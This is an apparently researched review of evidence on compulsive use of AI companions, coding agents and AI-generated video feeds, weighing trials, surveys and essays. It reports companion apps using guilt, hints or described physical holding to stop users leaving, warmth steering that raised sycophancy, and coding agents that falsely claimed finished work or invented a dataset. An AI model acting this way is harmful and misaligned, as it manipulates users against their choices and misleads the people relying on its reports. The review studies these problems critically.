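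Other qualities of a companion's replies are very predictable. Some users in the study by Shen and colleagues said they were hooked on constant compliments and validation. A companion that always praises the user is nothing like a variable-ratio schedule, and in the simple model of learning from surprise, its praise should soon stop producing prediction errors. Unpredictability therefore doesn't explain why people would keep returning for affection they know they will get.

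Gambling has no real counterpart to the attachment, disclosure and ongoing relationship that AI companions involve. People tell companions things they have told nobody else, and may have months of shared history with a character, so leaving means giving something up. Character.AI, a popular roleplay service, warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". Users of Replika, another companion app, reported reactions resembling grief when it removed its erotic roleplay feature (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*).

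### An experiment on warmth

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial so far of how a chatbot's manner affects attachment. They varied what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of personal interest in the user. To do this in measured steps, they used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

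new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector.

The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one impersonal. They adjusted its numbers until adding the vector made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made impersonal ones more likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model behaved as usual at 0 and was warmest at 1. In a preliminary test with 297 people, ratings of warmth rose steadily with λ, while the replies remained almost as coherent.

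A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override it by asking for a different manner. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted models given written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point, even at settings stronger than those in the main trial.

The main trial consisted of two studies with a total of 3,534 people. In the repeated-exposure study, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the single-exposure study, another 1,506 had only one session and answered another survey a month later. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned the value of λ, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British government policy), and whether the chatbot could remember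 earlier conversations. They did not vary how fast the chatbot replied.

The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) in the repeated-exposure study. Participants gave all ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
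| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Over the month, the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth, as ratings of the warm versions fell slightly and ratings of the cold ones rose. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased in all groups, and faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern associated with addiction in incentive-sensitisation theory.

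That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, and people still found them more engaging than the cold ones at the end. The measure of wanting was sadness that the conversations had ended, which resembles missing a friend more than the urge a drug user feels on seeing a syringe. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. The intention to seek AI companionship is a better measure. It was 5.83 percentage points higher with the warm versions (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46), and 7.50 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed policy.

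The researchers also estimated trends in each person's sadness and liking. They classed 23.0% of people as showing signs of dependency because their sadness rose while their liking fell. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more fell into this group, an increase of about 4 percentage points. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, the increase was one in 11, or about 9 points. However, the classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose liking fell very slightly could count as showing signs of dependency without having any difficulty stopping.

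Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found the median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a λ of 0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore be fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

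At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. They received a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest with moderately warm versions but also high with the coldest one, and overall the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. This fits with growing attachment, but the two groups came from separate studies, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people between them.

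A month after a single session, people who had talked to a warm version were no more likely to intend to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. The 5.83-point difference was measured on the last day of the four-week study. The researchers did not survey the four-week participants again, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

Talking to warm chatbots for four weeks had no measurable effect, good or bad, on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing compared with talking to cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

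Two other results complicate the idea that a continuing relationship creates attachment. Giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants noticed it. They found warm versions without a memory more personalised than cold ones, so people may feel that a chatbot knows them when it doesn't. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the user, raising its score on standard sycophancy tests from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Some of the effect attributed to warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy.

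The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment when the schedule of use stays the same. It provides much less evidence about compulsive use, because the researchers paid people to have one short conversation a day. This design could not show whether people would stay up late using the chatbot, or try to quit and fail.

### Starting and stopping chatbot use

Daily use of a companion chatbot does not seem to addict people quickly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving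 Targets* (2026). This finding counts against any theory that companions are inherently addictive. But most of the participants had presumably not been looking for a companion, and a person who downloads Replika after a bereavement might respond very differently.

People who wanted social contact more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships with other people. The experiment did not vary how much people wanted social contact or how humanlike they found the chatbot, so it cannot show that these links are causal.

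Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of stopping by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

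Most of these people (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so they were not typical companion users. The result suggests that a chatbot can do social harm by replacing small contacts with other people, even if the user doesn't become attached to it or struggle to stop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes a similar route for companions, in which sustained use lowers wellbeing by reducing interaction with people.

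Stopping reduced loneliness more for people who had held an account for longer, but their usual daily time with AI made no difference. The study was less informative about compulsion. Scores for problematic use fell in both groups and did not differ significantly between them at the follow-up. The two-week group reported using AI less than the others, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some people who would have found it hardest, and those who took part relied heavily on blocking software to stop.

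OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran another randomised trial of extended use. It compared text chatbots with chatbots that spoke in a neutral or engaging voice, and personal conversations with other kinds, but it did not vary reply speed either. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the trial measured emotional dependence and problematic use on separate scales. A companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), argues that heavy use alone cannot explain the psychological effects of chatbots, because the user and the chatbot influence each other's behaviour.

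### Messages that discourage leaving

When users tell an AI companion that they have to go, they create their own stopping cue. De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond to these farewells. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. Most people left without saying goodbye, so an app's reply to a farewell can influence only a minority of departures.

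The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user in the conversations leading up to them, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells real. The apps' replies were genuine. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used a tactic such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a description of physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never used such a tactic.

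To test whether the tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to stop using the app |
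|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. Hinting at something more to say worked best, and it did not make people want to abandon the app. A company that measured only engagement and cancellations would therefore see no reason to remove it. Curiosity explained much of its effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of the five tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the user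 repeated that they wanted to leave.

This effect did not require attachment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and five minutes is too little time to form a deep bond. The hint is closer to an unpredictable reward, because the user doesn't know whether the withheld remark will be interesting. But it is a single well-timed message, and its effect does not depend on many rapid exchanges. The experiment also measured a delay in leaving of only a minute or two, in people who had no history with the companion. It shows that apps can interfere with a decision to leave, but not that they cause compulsive use.

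### People who describe themselves as addicted

Better evidence of compulsion comes from people who have tried to stop. Shen and colleagues sorted the self-described addictions in their sample of Reddit entries into three types. "Escapist roleplay" (125 entries) means immersion in fictional worlds, often with several characters. "Pseudosocial companion" (86) means emotional attachment to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner. "Epistemic rabbit hole" (13) means compulsively asking questions. They did not assign a type to the other 110 entries.

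Only two entries, both in the question-asking group, mentioned instant feedback as a contributing feature, while 33 described intimate relationships and 23 described loneliness. In the roleplay group, 22 mentioned being able to customise characters and stories. These counts are weak evidence that speed is unimportant, because people may not notice its effect on them. In the slot machine experiment by Harris and colleagues, players made far more errors at the fastest speed but felt no less in control than at slower speeds.

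The types also differed in what helped people stop. Of the 19 roleplayers who tried hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories or drawing, 18 found them helpful. Spending more time with real people helped all four companion users who reported trying it but none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that companion users were missing company and roleplayers were missing a story. Simply trying to break the habit, for example by deleting the app, helped 13 people and did not help 15.

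The sample cannot show how common such problems are, and it may misrepresent the balance between the types. The researchers searched 14 Reddit forums for posts about addiction, used software to select the most relevant, and added up to three popular comments on each. Nobody examined the writers clinically. Roleplay may be the most common type in the sample because roleplayers are more likely to post on Reddit, and the researchers had to choose one type for entries that fitted two.

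Teenagers have given similar accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes young people who quit Character.AI and came back days or weeks later. One wrote, "I've deleted the app countless times, but I always end up reinstalling it", and said that this happened when they felt low. Teenagers asked how to quit in 36 of the posts (11%). A larger project, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), gathered 9,172 quotations from 2,254 posts on the main Character.AI forum alone. That is too many to dismiss as a few odd cases, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many teenagers use the service.

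### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Some psychologists think the word "addiction" is premature. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, point out that at least four questionnaires on ChatGPT addiction had already appeared, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. In their view, a false alarm could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

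The questionnaires used to measure problematic AI use have serious flaws. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies, more than half of them on students. One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first statement describes a loss of control, but the second could come from anyone who finds ChatGPT more useful than a search engine. If the answers are added up, an enthusiastic user who has no difficulty stopping can get a fairly high score. Another questionnaire's measure of "functional dependence" mostly captured trust in the chatbot's answers, and one study borrowed seven questions from a fast-food addiction scale.

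Social media research has the same problem. Maurage and Billieux (2026), in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, found that the questions in such scales fell into two groups, which a single total score combines. Core signs of problematic use were weakly linked to psychological problems and poor sleep, while peripheral signs, which can reflect harmless enthusiasm, had almost no link to either.

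The best reply to this criticism comes from people who have repeatedly deleted an app and reinstalled it. They report impaired control, and some also report distress and neglected schoolwork, all of which sceptics ask to see evidence of. Their accounts do not depend on a questionnaire that treats preference as a symptom. The accounts are unverified, and some of the writers may use "addicted" loosely, but a moral panic among outsiders would be a strange explanation for all of them when the users themselves are asking for help.

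Some people use chatbots compulsively, but the existing questionnaires are too poor to show how many. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a psychiatric review by Vasiliu (2026), suggests that attachment, humanlike qualities and "instant reinforcement" may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people, but it does not propose a new diagnosis. For product design, it matters less whether doctors eventually adopt the word "addiction" than whether users can stop when they want to.

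### Attachment or event frequency

Attachment explains the findings on companions better than event frequency does. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm and cold chatbots had the same schedule of short daily conversations, yet people became more attached to the warm ones. Attachment also explains relapse better. Event frequency acts during a session, so it could help explain why someone stays for three hours instead of one. Loneliness and missing the relationship better explain why a teenager reinstalls an app on a bad evening two weeks after deleting it. However, gamblers also relapse after long breaks, and rapid play might help form a habit that later brings people back.

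Attachment is only part of the explanation. Escapist roleplay was the most common type of self-described addiction, and many of those users seemed to want a world to escape into more than a partner. The farewell experiments show that curiosity can keep people in a conversation even when they have no attachment to the chatbot. The steering vector made the chatbot more flattering as well as warmer, so "attachment" is also a loose term for what it changed.

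The main reason to doubt that event frequency matters for AI companions is a lack of evidence, because researchers have varied warmth, topic, memory and farewells but not the speed of replies. Speed is most likely to matter when users regenerate replies repeatedly, since they then see new results almost as fast as on a slot machine. In ordinary conversation, a rule that delayed each reply by a few seconds would not make the companion less warm or stop it from trying to keep departing users by saying it has one more thing to tell them.

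## Coding tools and other task agents

Coding agents share two features with gambling that companion chat mostly lacks. An attempt can plainly succeed or fail, and someone often has to pay for it. But a single run can take minutes, so a developer running one agent sees far fewer outcomes per hour than a slot machine player. Nearly all the research on task agents concerns software, although people also use them for documents, data analysis and scientific experiments.

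### One cycle with a coding agent

A developer describes a change to a program and waits while a coding agent edits files and runs commands. The result may work, fail or only seem to work. After inspecting it, the developer accepts it, asks for a correction or starts again.

Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, recorded this cycle in 11 students with programming experience. Each worked for 20 minutes with an agent and 20 with a chat assistant that suggested changes for the student to apply. The students sent the agent 65 requests in total and the assistant 76. Handing over more of the work made the cycle slightly slower, with each student averaging one request every 3.4 minutes with the agent and every 2.9 minutes with the assistant.

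When students used the agent, they judged the result by looking at the running program in 83% of cycles. They read the code in only about a third of cycles, compared with about two-thirds when they used the assistant. Running a program shows whether a button works, but it may not reveal a security flaw.

First impressions of an agent's work are often wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these users, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but incorrect.

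### Parallel agents

An agent that returns a result every 10 minutes gives its user 6 outcomes an hour. Eight such agents give 48, although each one still takes 10 minutes:

outcomes per hour = number of agents × 60 ÷ minutes per run.

| Activity | Outcomes per hour | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with 10-minute runs | 6 | 10 minutes |
| One agent, as the students used it | 18 | 3.4 minutes |
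| Eight agents with 10-minute runs | 48 | 75 seconds |
| Live roulette at an online casino | 67 | 54 seconds |
| Slot machine with a 5-second interval | 720 | 5 seconds |
| Online slots at the British speed limit | 1,440 | 2.5 seconds |

Eight agents come fairly close to the pace of live roulette but produce a fifteenth as many outcomes as the five-second slot machine. Matching that machine would take 120 agents and leave the developer five seconds to deal with each result.

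The formula assumes that the developer spends no time on the results. Suppose inspecting a result and writing the next request takes two minutes. The developer can then handle at most 30 results an hour, however many agents are running. Six agents are enough to reach that limit, since each one works for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. Adding more agents raises the event frequency only if the developer spends less time inspecting results.

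Many developers do seem to limit how much they inspect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Agents also ask permission for actions such as reading sensitive files or running risky commands, and 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. People who gave their agents more independence tended to do this more.

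Waits of several minutes weaken the comparison with slot machines. Harris and colleagues found that people made more errors when a slot machine spun every 1.5 seconds, but a developer who has been waiting for 10 minutes is under no such time pressure. In the experiment by Burke and colleagues, mice learned no more per hour from rewards a minute apart than from rewards 10 minutes apart. If people learn in the same way, someone who gets 48 outcomes an hour might not form a habit any faster than someone who gets 6.

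However, some developers don't take a break while an agent runs, and instead work on something else or start more agents. In *The wait-gate has a paid skip* (2026), the developer Philip Ward compares this to Farmville, a game in which players plant crops and return later to harvest them. A finished task is like a ripe crop, and harvesting it leaves an empty plot that seems to need planting. Nobody had told Ward to keep every plot full. Once, while filling in a dull form, Ward checked the app hoping to find a finished task, even though no agents were running.

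This kind of checking differs from rapid betting because looking at an agent doesn't make it finish sooner, whereas each press of a slot machine's button buys another chance to win. Ward's experience is more like checking a phone for messages, which people can do compulsively even when they don't get many messages an hour.

### Why developers compare agents to slot machines

Developers often make the gambling comparison. In *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, attributes nights and weekends of coding to rapid feedback. Nearly a dozen developers described a "slot machine" effect to LeadDev, and several said their sleep had suffered. One often works with agents into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car during the working day. In the Taiwanese news report *AI編程工具恐成癮* (商傳媒, 2026), Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder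 of the software company Rootly, makes the same comparison and says agents disrupted his sleep for months. These accounts are worrying, but a journalist looking for such stories will find them even if they are rare.

People who compare these tools to gambling usually cite their unpredictable success, the price of each attempt, output that is almost right, and usage limits that users can pay to lift.

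Success is unpredictable with both coding agents and slot machines, but a developer can improve the odds by describing a task better or dividing it into smaller parts. A slot machine player can't influence the next spin. Slot machines also pay back less than players stake on average, whereas 76% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues thought that agents justified their cost. A favourable average doesn't rule out compulsion, since unpredictable rewards changed the behaviour of rats that had no money to lose. But it does mean that persistence can be worthwhile with a coding agent, unlike with a slot machine.

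Only some users of coding tools pay for each attempt themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where spending on one coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company paid and set no limit, so its developers had no losses of their own to chase. Someone with a flat subscription pays nothing extra until the allowance runs out. Hobbyists and freelancers who pay for each use are closest to gamblers, because a failed attempt costs them money and they may want to try again so that the money isn't wasted.

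In a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, 66% of developers said they spent more time fixing AI code that was "almost right", as 商傳媒 reports. Such code resembles a slot machine's near miss, in which the reels stop one symbol short of a jackpot. But a near miss has no bearing on the next spin, whereas a program that fails one test is often closer to working than one that fails ten. The error message may also show what to fix, so trying again is often sensible. The risk is that the last fault is much harder to fix than it looks, and each attempt seems likely to be the last one needed.

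Usage limits are common too, and 39% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had reached one before finishing a task. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has limits per session and per week. Ward describes having to wait four hours or pay to continue, and feeling distressed at the interruption and good when access returned. Such a limit is a firmer stopping cue than a message that users can dismiss. But the option to pay undermines it, and the offer may arrive in the middle of a task, when stopping is hardest. Gamblers could not pay to skip Norsk Tipping's mandatory breaks.

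Distress at a limit is weak evidence of addiction, because most people dislike interruptions. Ward acknowledges this and considers the search for a finished task while filling in the form more telling. Ward doubts that the tools push people to use them more, at least so far. A provider could learn more from its own records by comparing how often people pay when they reach a limit mid-task and between tasks. If nearly all the extra payments come mid-task, the wish to finish something explains them better than a craving for the tool.

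### Absorption in AI-assisted coding

Vibe coding means using AI to produce large amounts of code, often with no plan for anyone to read it. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, an essay published by the AI company fast.ai, Thomas (2026) argues that it can produce the "dark flow" that gambling researchers describe in slot machine players. Ordinary flow requires clear signs of how well one is doing and a challenge that matches one's skill. Thomas thinks vibe coding provides neither and gives people an exaggerated sense of control. Thomas also compares code that seems impressive but proves useless to a loss disguised as a win.

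The main example is Armin Ronacher, a well-known software developer who wrote that he lost sleep after getting hooked on Claude, spent two months prompting it excessively, and built many tools that he barely used or that didn't work as he had expected. Usefulness cannot easily explain this behavior, so it is better evidence of compulsion than a complaint about long hours would be. But it is one person's account, and the essay includes no measurements of how absorbed developers become.

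Thomas also claims that slot machines and language models are both "explicitly engineered to maximize your psychological reaction". This overstates the similarity. Companies train models partly to give answers that people like, which can lead to flattery. But an answer that solves the problem at once would please a developer and end the session, whereas a slot machine has no task to finish.

Schutz and colleagues' EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, provide some evidence against absorption. They used the recordings to estimate how strongly the students were drawn towards what they were doing or wanted to withdraw from it. This measure stayed close to neutral with the agent, and strong responses in either direction occurred in 5% of the two-second recording windows, compared with 21% with the chat assistant. Mental load was higher with the agent.

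Thomas's argument would not predict high load and little motivation, because slot machine players in the "machine zone" supposedly feel effortlessly absorbed. But the experiment was very small, and only three students were recorded using the agent on their own projects. Twenty minutes in a laboratory may also feel very different from working on a favourite idea late at night.

### Felt and measured productivity

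A coding tool resembles a loss disguised as a win only if it leaves users worse off while they believe they have gained. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

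Thomas relies on this result, but it is based on tools from February to June 2025. In a follow-up, METR (2026) reported a second experiment that began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, developers from the original trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

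The true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence that current coding agents leave developers worse off.

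People may still overestimate how much they gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains in value. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies of perceived productivity were more positive than studies using objective measures.

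He and colleagues analysed records from 802 developers at the company, whose technology chief had asked for twice as many pull requests, or packages of proposed code changes. The monthly average rose from 21 per developer in early 2025 to 43 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and estimated that AI had increased output by about half at the level of use reached in April 2026, though other methods gave smaller estimates. The requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into more pieces.

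A pull request is not necessarily valuable, and as their number grew, the share that received a substantive human review fell from a peak of about 48% to about 21%. Reversals and later fixes did not become more common, which is reassuring, although some faults may take longer to appear. AI-generated work can also take up colleagues' time. In a company case study, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of respondents said they had dealt with colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

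Even if developers gain on average, a single task can be a disguised loss. In *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, the AI researcher Thomas Jiralerspong (2026) tells a story, based on personal experience, in which an agent's experiment seems to beat the previous best method by 15%. When a friend asks about the data, it turns out that the agent had invented a dataset of 1,000 entries, only five of them distinct. Jiralerspong uses "Slop Cliff" for the point where a person's real productivity falls while their felt productivity keeps rising.

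A slot machine player can discover a disguised loss by looking at the balance, but in this story the researcher had to ask the right question. The error could have lasted for months. However, the developers who told Wu and colleagues about false claims of completion had evidently noticed them. Users may become suspicious of a tool that often reports success wrongly, so researchers would need to measure how many false reports users miss before concluding that such reports encourage overuse.

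### The Coddy survey

A survey seems to show widespread loss of control among developers who use AI coding tools. *The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026) presents the results on behalf of Coddy Tech, an online platform that teaches programming and has its own AI assistant. In July 2026, the company surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least once a week, recruiting them through the online research panels Prolific and CloudResearch Connect.

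Of these developers, 43% had kept coding with AI after hours when they meant to stop, and 32% had delayed or skipped sleep to keep working. Coddy described 41% as "Hooked" because they agreed with at least three of four statements about signs of compulsive use, such as losing track of time or promising themselves just one more iteration.

The figures do not show how often any of this happened, so someone who stayed up late once could be counted the same as someone who does so every night. Losing track of time can be a sign that work is going well. Programmers stayed up late to fix bugs long before AI agents existed, and the survey had no comparison group of developers working without AI. People who join online research panels may also differ from other developers.

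Other answers are hard to reconcile with a high rate of addiction. Only 25% wished they could cut back, and 61% said the rewards outweighed the toll. Only 17% would give up AI coding tools for a month, while 42% would give up social media, but few people need social media to do their jobs. The "Hooked" group was more likely to credit AI with a raise (29%, compared with 5% of the others), and a raise is an ordinary reason to keep working. A more troubling result is that 16% of all respondents said the strain had affected a friendship or other personal relationship.

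Some coverage has also misreported the results. Spektor wrote that heavy users were 51% more likely than others to report burnout, without saying how common burnout was in either group. 商傳媒 reported instead that 51% of developers thought overuse could lead to burnout.

### Working hours and fatigue

Records of developers' activity show a modest increase in work at unusual hours. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of activity outside each developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. These figures probably exaggerate the extra hours, because every additional pull request leaves a timestamp. Extra days accounted for at most about a fifth of the increase in output.

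Other records point to a similar or smaller change. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that, outside working hours, developers saved 37.2% of changes containing AI code and 35.8% of other changes. It found no consistent difference at weekends.

Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that developers studied by Multitudes, a company that analyses software teams, merged 27.2% more pull requests and, outside their normal hours, saved 19.6% more changes. But if total changes grew as fast as pull requests, the share saved outside normal hours would have fallen slightly.

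In a LeadDev survey of engineers, 45% said they were working more hours than a year earlier, up from 38% in the 2025 survey. Long hours can damage health and relationships whatever their cause, but they are not evidence of compulsive use.

None of these figures measures lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down. There is better evidence that working with agents is tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, very or extremely demanding. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of technical users said agents increased their mental load, while 51% said agents reduced it. Exhaustion might therefore come from checking so much work, even in someone who could easily stop.

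### Explanations other than compulsion

Useful tools can make people work longer for sensible reasons. A developer who can now build in one evening what used to take a week gives up more by going to bed early. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* often used agents for unfamiliar work or for tasks they would otherwise have put off, so finishing one task may make the next one possible. The median respondent in METR's survey would hypothetically have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries, but it is consistent with people finding the tools valuable.

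In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% of developers also said that agents made coding more enjoyable. In *Some Days I Hate My Coding Agents*, the developer Markus Eisele (2026) describes a "creation high" when an idea becomes possible. He says it is hard to close the laptop because there is always something else to build, though someone absorbed in a hobby might say the same.

Half of the developers in the Coddy survey said their employer expected more output because of AI, and the head of Multitudes thinks such expectations contributed to longer hours. Scientific American describes research by the University of California, Berkeley, at an American technology company that did not require its staff to use AI. Staff there still took on more tasks, worked longer and sent requests to AI during lunch. Pressure from colleagues, fear of layoffs or the appeal of the tools themselves could explain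 this.

These explanations probably account for most of the extra work that surveys and activity records have found. They don't account as easily for someone like Ronacher, who spent two months losing sleep over tools that were often useless. Late-night use should stop at different points depending on which explanation is right.

| Main cause | Late-night use should fall when | It may continue when |
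|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The results no longer help | The work is dull but worth doing |
| Enjoyment | The work becomes boring | Nobody needs the results |
| Employer pressure | Targets ease or a holiday begins | The person would rather stop |
| Compulsion | None of these changes is enough | The person has decided to stop and no longer values or enjoys the work |

One late night isn't enough to tell these causes apart, since people can also miss a bedtime because a project is useful and enjoyable. The evidence for compulsive use would be stronger if a developer with no deadline repeatedly worked past their own stopping time, even on nights when they said the work was neither useful nor enjoyable. If this continued for weeks while their sleep or relationships suffered, it would be compulsive use in the usual sense.

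Researchers would also have to rule out misjudgement. Suppose that another attempt takes 10 minutes and would save an hour if it worked. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is 30%, because the expected saving is 18 minutes, but not if the chance is 10%, because the expected saving is only 6 minutes. A developer who believes the chance is 30% when it is really 10% may keep going all evening, but should stop after seeing a record of how often such attempts have worked. Better information won't solve the problem for a developer who knows the chance is 10%, wants to go to bed and still sends another request.

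## Feeds of generated images and video

Feeds of generated images and video come closer to the rhythm of a slot machine than chat or coding agents do. Developers may stay up late with coding agents because the work is useful or an employer expects it, but those reasons rarely apply to watching AI-made videos. Researchers have barely studied these feeds, and the nearest evidence comes from short-video apps such as TikTok, where most clips are filmed rather than generated.

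### Watching and making

A feed of generated media contains two loops. In the first, the viewer watches a clip or swipes past it, then gets another. A viewer who watches ten-second clips to the end sees 360 an hour, while one who swipes after three seconds sees 1,200, close to the 1,440 spins an hour that British rules allow on online slots.

The viewer decides when each clip ends, so the pace depends partly on how good the clips are. Suppose someone spends 20 seconds on a clip they like and 2 seconds on one they don't. If p is the share of clips they like,

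clips per hour = 3,600 ÷ (20p + 2(1 − p)).

| Share of clips the viewer likes | Clips per hour | Liked clips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 947 | 95 |
| 20% | 643 | 129 |
| 50% | 327 | 164 |
| 80% | 220 | 176 |

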